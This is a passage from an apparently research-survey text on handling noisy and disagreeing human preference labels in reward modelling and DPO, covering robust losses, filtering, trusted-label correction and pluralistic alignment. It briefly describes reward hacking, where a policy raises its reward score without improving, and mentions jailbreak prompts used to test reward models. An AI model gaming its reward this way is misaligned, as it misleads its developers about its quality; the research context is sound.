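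The mixture comes closest to what a developer might expect from a robust loss, because a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect. That helps only if the model is right. If the model has learned to overrate length, a correct label for a concise answer could have a margin of −5, and the mixture would correct the mistake with a gradient about 50 times smaller than in ordinary training.

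### The guarantee behind rDPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO. They adapted a correction that Natarajan and colleagues had published for ordinary classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). As *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates it, the original allows a different error rate for each class:

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-e_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - e_y\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-e_{-1}-e_{+1}}$$

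where $t$ is the prediction, $y$ is the label (1 or −1), and $e_y$ is the rate at which errors flip a true label $y$. Setting both rates to $\varepsilon$ gives the rDPO loss. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) warns that the corrected loss may not be convex even if the original is, which would make it harder to minimise. With the Bradley–Terry loss this isn't a problem, because the correction only adds a straight line in the margin.

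Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the rDPO policy, compared with the best possible one, is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for a policy with $d$ parameters and a dataset of $n$ pairs. Four times as many pairs halve the limit. A flip rate of 20% raises it by a factor of 1.67, so it takes 2.8 times as much data to get back to the same limit, just as the earlier calculation for random flips found.

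The guarantee assumes that the flip rate is below one half and is the same for every pair, regardless of what the responses contain. It also assumes a simplified log-linear policy and a starting model whose responses cover the features that matter. A large language model meets the last two conditions only loosely, and real raters mislabel some pairs more often than others.

*Provably Robust DPO* tested rDPO on film-review sentiment and single-turn dialogue. At a 40% flip rate in the sentiment data, DPO got worse, while rDPO held steady throughout training. Researchers who add the flips themselves know what value of $\varepsilon$ to use, but *Peer Loss Functions* calls the need to know the error rates a bottleneck for such methods in practice.

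The rate of label errors is hard to estimate. The agreement between researchers and raters suggested that about 25% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated 39% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, using an error-finding program called Cleanlab. Their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of pairs in the training set, so they apparently checked each response separately. A good response can lose to a better one, and a program that checks only the losing response would flag that correct label as an error.

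Overestimating the rate can do more damage than ignoring the errors. If 70% of labels favour response A, the corrected preference depends on the assumed rate like this:

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share for A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 30% | 100% |
| 39% | 141% |

No share can exceed 100%, so if the assumed label error rate is 30% or more, the unbiased and mixture losses both push the two rewards apart without limit.

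### Losses for errors that depend on the responses

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than others, so Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, uses the mixture loss with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression estimates the rate from the two responses' lengths, the probabilities the policy assigns them, and their implicit rewards. Training starts with the regression, then alternates between updating it and updating the policy. If the estimated rate for a pair is above 50%, training pushes the policy toward the response the rater rejected.

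They tested FA-DPO by flipping labels according to a rule. A logistic function of the same kinds of features gave each pair a score, and they flipped every pair that scored above 0.8. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Loss | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 20% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
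|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 75.2% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| rDPO | 74.0% | 64.0% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| FA-DPO | 78.8% | 78.9% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

rDPO did no better than plain DPO here, which suggests that its guarantee depends heavily on errors being unrelated to the responses. FA-DPO was as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, but the test suited it. The flips followed a logistic rule, which is the kind of pattern its flip model can learn. The researchers did make the task harder by letting the flip model see only the length features, but human mistakes are unlikely to follow any such rule so neatly.

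Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Pythia-1B, on the original UltraFeedback labels. FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO. A language model produced those labels, so even this test doesn't show how the method handles human mistakes.

The theory also has a gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates become accurate if the policy already has the right preferences, but in real training both start out wrong.

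FA-DPO also can't represent the simplest kind of systematic error, a bias towards one kind of response, because the features it uses to predict flipped labels stay the same when you swap the chosen and rejected responses. It can learn that raters make more mistakes when the two responses differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer one.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, doesn't estimate flip rates. It trains on ratings of single responses and compares each rating with the model's predictions for similar responses. The cost of matching rating $r_i$ with the prediction $\hat r_j$ for another response is

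$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are numerical summaries of the two texts, called embeddings, and $\ell$ is the usual loss. An optimal transport algorithm finds the cheapest way to match ratings with predictions, but it only has to match a fixed share of them. Suppose the model gives high scores to several nearly identical correct answers about boiling water, and one of them has a low rating. That rating is expensive to match, so the algorithm leaves it out of the training step.

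The developer still has to guess the error rate, because the best share of labels to match was roughly one minus the share that were wrong. The method also depends on the source of the embeddings. Pan and colleagues took theirs from an existing reward model and trained only a small network on top, so that model's preferences may have influenced which responses counted as similar.

They flipped labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the three datasets with the fewest suspected errors of the five they had checked. HH-RLHF, which had many more, wasn't among the test datasets. These are the average squared errors on unaltered test ratings:

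| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Similarity, but every rating matched | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Some ratings left out, without similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM, which does both | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of SelectiveRM's gain comes from leaving ratings out, so it is essentially a filter that runs during training. Policies trained with its reward models also scored higher on three safety tests than policies trained with ordinary reward models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 0.745 on HarmBench instead of 0.727. But all the reward models were trained on data with added label flips. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when systematic errors look like a real preference.

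Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict what the reward model can learn instead of correcting the labels. Their reward is a sum of factors that can't be negative:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k$$

$\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in a response, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor across the whole dataset. If accuracy had a weight of 2 and politeness 0.5, a response with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for politeness would get a reward of 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.0. The actual factors are learned and have no names. Training treats both $\theta_k$ and $\Phi_k$ as uncertain and favours solutions in which most factors are close to zero. This is meant to remove accidental patterns, such as a preference for a phrase that only a few labels support.

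Duan and colleagues report that their method reduces reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better, and performs better on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives. The method could plausibly help with scattered errors, but it would probably not remove a preference for longer responses that most raters share. A length factor would explain many labels at once, so training would tend to keep it.

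### Can a loss replace filtering?

PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods, includes rDPO and adds no artificial label flips. The table shows average gold rewards for Llama3-8B. The cleaned data leave out pairs whose label conflicted with the scores of a majority of six reward models.

| Dataset | DPO, original data | rDPO, original data | rDPO, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
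| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 4.240 | 5.390 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.656 | 3.789 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 4.900 | 6.036 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.811 | 6.155 |

On every dataset, rDPO scored lower than DPO on the original data, and cleaning didn't close the gap. On three of the four datasets, cleaning helped rDPO about as much as DPO. On Anthropic-HH, for example, it added 1.15 points for rDPO and 1.29 for DPO. If rDPO had already dealt with most of the label errors, cleaning should have helped it less.

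But the comparison may be unfair to rDPO. Its loss pushes every margin up by an extra fixed amount, so at the same $\beta$ and learning rate it can move the policy further from the starting model than DPO does. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* argues that $\beta$ strongly affects how well DPO withstands low-quality data. A fair comparison would require tuning $\beta$ for each loss, as well as $\varepsilon$ for rDPO. DPO also beat all seven of the other algorithms on three of the four original datasets, which may mean the settings happened to suit it.

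The results from Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion, though. With no added label flips, their rDPO policy had a win rate of 65.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 67.0% for DPO. On HH_Golden, whose chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones, rDPO had 77.3% and DPO had 87.0%. Each test used 1,000 prompts, so the first gap could be due to chance, but the second is too large. HH_Golden probably contains few wrong labels, so a loss that assumes many would overcorrect.

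A corrected loss can restore the size of the reward gaps, but no loss can recover the information that the flips destroyed, because the training labels are still the same. For example, with 400 votes on a close pair, A's share of the votes has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 to correct for 20% flips raises that to 4.2 points.

A filter can add information if it uses an accurate outside model or new human judgements. It can also remove pairs with vague prompts or two harmful responses, which correcting for flipped labels would not fix. When Yeh and Li selected complex prompts without looking at the labels, rDPO's average reward rose on all four datasets, including from 4.240 to 4.951 on Anthropic-HH. They suggest that robust losses may benefit more from informative prompts than from cleaner labels.

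A developer can both filter labels and use a loss that corrects for errors, but has to lower the assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ after filtering. Suppose filtering cuts the share of wrong labels from 25% to 10%. If 95% of raters prefer A, about 86% of the remaining labels will favor A. Correcting for the old error rate of 25% would put the share of raters who prefer A at 122%, and training would again push the rewards apart without limit.

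### A minority that looks like noise

Now suppose nobody makes any mistakes. Of the raters who compare a blunt response with a gentle one, 80% prefer the blunt one and 20% prefer the gentle one. The developer assumes that 20% of labels are wrong and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. The corrected share for the gentle response is

$$\frac{0.2 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0$$

The unbiased and mixture losses would both train the model to predict that nobody wants the gentle response. The blunt response's lead would be 1.39 with the ordinary loss, but with either correction it would grow for as long as training continued. Label smoothing instead overstates the gentle response's share, raising it to 32%.

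More labels don't help, because different mixtures of dissent and error produce the same votes:

| Raters who really prefer the gentle response | Labels flipped at random | Labels for the gentle response | Correct reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 20% | 2.20 |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | Unlimited |

If each pair has one label from an unknown rater, the data look the same in all three cases, so any loss that depends only on the labels treats them alike. The choice of $\varepsilon$ determines how much the reward model reflects the minority's preference.

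The newer methods share this weakness. If SelectiveRM is set to match 80% of ratings, it could minimize its loss by leaving out the 20% that contradict the majority's view of similar responses. FA-DPO would raise its estimated flip rate for the kinds of pairs on which the minority tends to dissent.

Developers can roughly estimate the rate of label errors from control items, which are comparisons with an indisputable answer. If raters fail 3% of control items in which one response answers the wrong prompt, careless errors probably don't explain why 20% of raters disagree with the majority on other pairs. But people make more mistakes on hard pairs than on control items, so 3% is only a lower limit.

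### What a small trusted set adds

A developer can also get careful labels for a small part of the data and use them to correct the rest. Suppose an AI judge chooses the friendly response in 74% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs of the same kind, people choose the friendly response 48% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 70% of the time. The judge seems to favour friendliness by 22 points, so subtracting this from 74% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

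With few trusted labels, the 22 points may themselves be well off. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of the correction when the trusted set is small or the judge's bias seems slight. At half strength, the estimate in the example would be 63%. In this simplified case, their formula for the average squared error is lowest when the strength of the correction is

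$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V/n}$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias, $n$ is the number of trusted labels, and $V$ is how much the difference between the human and AI labels varies from pair to pair. If people and the judge disagree on 30% of the pairs, a bias of 22 points calls for 97% of the correction, and a bias of 3 points for about 38%. ABC-Align makes the same kind of adjustment to each training step and estimates the right strength as it goes.

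Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs. They treated the existing labels on a small share of the pairs as trusted. For the rest, they mostly simulated the AI judge by flipping some labels at random. With 1% of labels trusted and 20% of the others flipped, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy. The best alternative, which always applies the full correction, reached 70%, and training on the trusted labels alone gave 64%.

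Random flips don't test whether the method can correct a systematic bias, so Frankel and colleagues also used real reward models as judges, with 5% trusted labels:

| Judge's agreement with the dataset's labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
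| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The judge in the last row is an untrained model that agrees with the labels no more often than chance. Its choices should be useless, yet adding them seems to raise accuracy from 66% to 71%. ABC-Align also did better with the 74% judge than with the 82% one. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from steadier training or from chance rather than from corrected labels, and the gains of 3 to 7 points over the full correction need replication.

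The same approach could help separate dissent from error in human labels. The developer would ask new raters to judge 200 pairs like the blunt and gentle ones, with plenty of time and a chance to reconsider. If the raters choose the blunt response in nearly all the pairs, most of the original 20% were mistakes. If they still choose the gentle one in about 40 pairs, the minority preference is real. The standard error is under 3 percentage points, so 200 labels are enough to tell these cases apart.

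The result depends on who supplies the trusted labels and how the developer combines them. If the developer used the majority label from three raters on each pair, the 20% minority would shrink to about 10%. If a few like-minded experts labelled all 200 pairs, the minority could disappear.

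## Quality control when people want different things

Quality controls that treat dissent as error are based on the assumption that each preference pair has one right label. This assumption fails when people consistently want different things from a response. A developer who wants to serve both users who like blunt advice and users who like gentle advice needs to know how many there are of each, and a filter that raises agreement removes that information.

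### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 pairs that the dataset's developers had dropped. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

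The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
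| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Two rarer causes each accounted for 5% or less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements reflect individual preferences or unclear prompts rather than rater error.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, and their list has no category for careless ratings. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a difference in length may be present without causing a split vote. Counting the same features in pairs that raters agreed on would have shown how often that happens. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). The study does show that most disagreements have a plausible explanation other than carelessness, which is reason enough not to delete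 them automatically.

Reward model scores don't seem to reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicated that raters had disagreed. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair that raters disagreed on as more contested than a random pair they agreed on. On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

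Training on every rater's label didn't help, and the score was 0.438. The reward model became less confident, including on pairs the raters agreed on, where its average confidence fell from 79% to 67%.

AI judges had the same problem. One picked a winner about as often when MultiPref's annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Of the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying with a request and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. A model deliberately trained to be cautious would therefore lose points.

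### What one reward model learns from two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one reward model learns from people with different preferences. They call anything that affects a label but isn't shown to the reward model "hidden context", such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

They prove that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each response by how often people prefer it, averaged over all the alternatives:

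$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan, and raters compare three responses: blunt criticism, gentle criticism and pure praise. No rater makes a mistake, but 60% rank the responses in that order, while the other 40% put gentle criticism first, praise second and blunt criticism last.

Blunt criticism beats each of the others 60% of the time. Gentle criticism beats blunt criticism only 40% of the time but beats praise every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks gentle criticism first, although most raters prefer the blunt version. Voting can change that:

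| Label on each pair | Blunt criticism | Gentle criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 68% | 18% |
| Majority of five | 68% | 66% | 16% |

With five votes per pair, the blunt response ranks first. Keeping only the pairs on which three raters agree also ranks it first. Every original label was an honest preference, so the extra votes correct no errors and only determine which group the policy will please.

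Raters can also influence a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer praise to gentle criticism, the gentle response's average would fall to 40% and blunt criticism would win. These raters would agree with each other and repeat their answers consistently, so the usual checks wouldn't catch them.

A Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users would lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% would gain 20. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 3.2 points, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit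 from comparisons alone. They warn that giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

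$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues extended this to graded labels. In their version, a difference of less than 0.5 between the two scores counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. The invented example below shows two pairs whose responses have equal average scores:

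| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

An ordinary reward model would score the two responses in each pair equally, although raters hardly care which response is better in one pair and are sharply divided over the other.

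On MultiPref, this model raised the AUROC for detecting disagreement from 0.458 to 0.615, while its accuracy at predicting raters' choices stayed at 66%. An AUROC of 0.615 is still closer to guessing (0.5) than to reliable detection. The earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of each preference, reached 0.549 and was much less accurate at predicting raters' choices.

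Filtering out disagreement before training would remove most of what these models learn from. If a developer kept only pairs on which three raters gave the same verdict (A, B or a tie), about 14% of pairs like the divisive one would remain, and each would look unanimous, so the model would learn that people agree. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to avoid this by removing only logical contradictions and leaving differences of judgement for its distributional model. But for its specialist data, it accepted a quality rating only if at least two experts agreed on it, which removed some of the disagreement before training.

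Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, which combines labels from raters told to choose the more helpful response and raters told to choose the more harmless one. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the conflicting instructions without data on which raters received which instruction.

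The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One of the distributional models did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared responses by their average predicted scores, but only 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, about two points below the ordinary model's. The researchers didn't train policies with these reward models, so the benefit to users is unknown.

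A wide spread of scores can come from random clicking as well as from different values, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count careless and inconsistent choices as hidden context. If the hidden context is the instructions, a developer who records which ones each rater received can train separate models and doesn't need to infer the conflict.

### Predicting individual raters

Other methods try to predict each rater's answer. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) lists several, including models with a separate output for each rater and models that represent each rater by a set of learned numbers. Some use demographic information, with mixed results.

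Perspectivist models, which try to predict each person's own rating instead of one correct label, work less well for people with unusual opinions. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. Squared error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others, on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. On ratings from 0 to 100, this would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The number of labels a rater had contributed made no significant difference to the error.

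Some of this is unavoidable, because even a model that predicted the average rating for everybody would make larger errors on dissenters. Simple averages were one of the six families of algorithms in the study, but the more elaborate methods evidently didn't remove the disadvantage. The study can't separate people with unusual opinions from people who weren't paying attention, who are also hard to predict.

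Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably reduce prediction error, but partly because there would be fewer differing opinions to predict. They acknowledge that their results are correlations and that they didn't test the effect of raising agreement.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether a quality control does harm depends on how the developer plans to use raters' disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of model a developer could aim for. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

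Each aim needs something different from the labels:

| Aim | Controls that suit it | Controls that damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Checking each view for accuracy, requiring a minimum level of support | Keeping only the majority's choice |
| Steerable | Comparing raters with others who share their perspective | Removing raters who disagree with people outside their group |
| Distributional | Sampling raters to match the population, removing random clickers | Majority votes, dropping contested pairs |

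For an Overton model, it matters little whether 10% or 40% of raters hold a view, as long as the view reaches the threshold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people on which answers are reasonable. If the threshold is too low, the model may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.

To train a steerable model, developers need to know who gave each label, or at least which perspective it represents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models as one way to build such a model. Within a group, agreement becomes a useful measure again, because two people applying the same perspective should usually reach the same answer. But people within a group also disagree, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

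Distributional pluralism is the most sensitive to careless labels, because they change the proportions that the model should reproduce. If 10% of careful raters prefer a gentle response and 15% of all raters click at random, the gentle response gets 16% of the labels. Keeping every label would overstate the minority's share by more than half.

The developer also has to choose which population's preferences the model should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists all users, a local community, experts and marginalised groups as options, and notes that copying existing opinions can copy existing biases. A model can also match a population's overall preferences while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option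 A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%.

Ordinary training seems to move models away from this aim. When Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with surveys, the distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and the US public's rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance also rose for nearly all the other models they tested. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much the handling of disagreement contributed.

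### Should developers preserve disagreement?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that preference datasets should preserve disagreement between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even if this doesn't improve a model's performance. The paper's reasons are that preference data is one of the main ways the public's values enter a language model, and that merging differing labels into one creates a false consensus. It compares building a dataset to running a survey, and recommends defining the target population and recruiting raters to match it.

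They accept that some decisions need a single outcome, and use courts as an example. Judges issue one binding ruling by majority vote, but the court also records dissenting opinions, which later cases can draw on. A developer could likewise train on one label and keep the others on file. They also accept that sloppy work and misread instructions are errors, and that it is still hard to tell these apart from real disagreement.

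Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner discards answers that most people support, and that forcing raters to choose can manufacture a preference. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Participants could accept as many responses as they liked and gave a short reason each time. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had approval from at least two of the three people.

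Their opening example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. A rater who rejects one of these dates may be reading the question differently rather than getting a fact wrong.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance by testing whether people who accepted more responses chose less popular ones, and found no link. But random acceptance wouldn't produce a link either, because popularity would be a matter of luck. The written reasons are better evidence, but the paper quotes only a few. A reward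 model can also give two acceptable responses similar scores, so it doesn't discard the runner-up as completely as the argument implies.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that methods for representing diverse preferences assume the labels are preferences. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can also change the results dramatically. A personalised reward model trained on such answers would reproduce opinions that nobody holds. If two raters disagree because they read "helpful" differently, the developer should fix the question instead of building a model for each reading.

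*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement on subjective tasks as information, but adds that long or confusing tasks produce errors that look like real differences of opinion. It recommends shorter tasks, and asking whether clearer instructions would settle a disagreement before attributing it to personal judgement. *Omni-Reward* went further and gave raters an explicit criterion for each comparison, after removing the 23% of samples whose criterion was too vague or too specific. When raters judge which response follows a stated criterion, dissent is more likely to be a mistake. The developer can still represent different tastes by writing different criteria.

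Some questions need a single standard regardless of what raters think. If 30% of raters prefer a response with a false medical claim, giving that response 30% of the time makes a model worse rather than more representative. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing correct answers, which people can verify or overwhelmingly accept, from merely reasonable ones, and by letting developers impose safety limits.

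A firm safety rule can still depend on dissenting labels. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing a request if anyone thinks complying is unsafe, and a majority vote would discard the minority objections that should trigger a refusal. But if four raters each independently click "unsafe" by mistake 5% of the time, the rule would refuse 19% of harmless requests. The developer therefore has to remove careless labels while keeping valid objections, even those from a single rater.

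### Removing carelessness and keeping opinions

The safest reason to remove a label is evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on the opinion it expresses. *CEI* (2026), a dataset about the emotions implied in conversations, comes close to this. Its developers rejected incomplete records and flagged raters who gave the same emotion for more than 80% of scenarios. They also flagged contradictions, such as labelling a speaker joyful and then rating the feeling as strongly negative. They didn't count low kappa as a sign of bad work, and sent scenarios on which all three raters disagreed to an expert. (Where two of the three agreed, though, the majority's label became the official answer.)

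For preference pairs, similar evidence includes always picking the response on the left, choosing a response to the wrong prompt, and reversing many choices when the same pairs come up again. Disagreeing with the majority is not such evidence, and neither is failing a control item whose answer is a matter of taste.

Even these checks can flag raters with some opinions more often than others. A rater who finds nearly every response safe will look like someone who clicks "safe" without reading. Before removing flagged raters, a developer can compare their choices on contested pairs with everyone else's. If the flagged raters clearly favor one side, someone should read a sample of their work, because the check may be flagging them for their opinions. If the developer still removes them, it should report how much the labels shifted.

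All of this requires rater-level records. Muhumuza and colleagues had three labels per post and couldn't tell whether a disagreement came from a different standard for offensiveness or from a misreading. Their dataset also lacked the background information needed to model different groups. A useful record would contain each original label, an anonymous rater number, the order of the responses, the version of the instructions, any repeated judgements and the reason for any removal. The developer can mark rejected labels instead of deleting them. Another team could then restore the dissenting labels, apply a stricter check or train on the majority's choice, and compare the resulting models.
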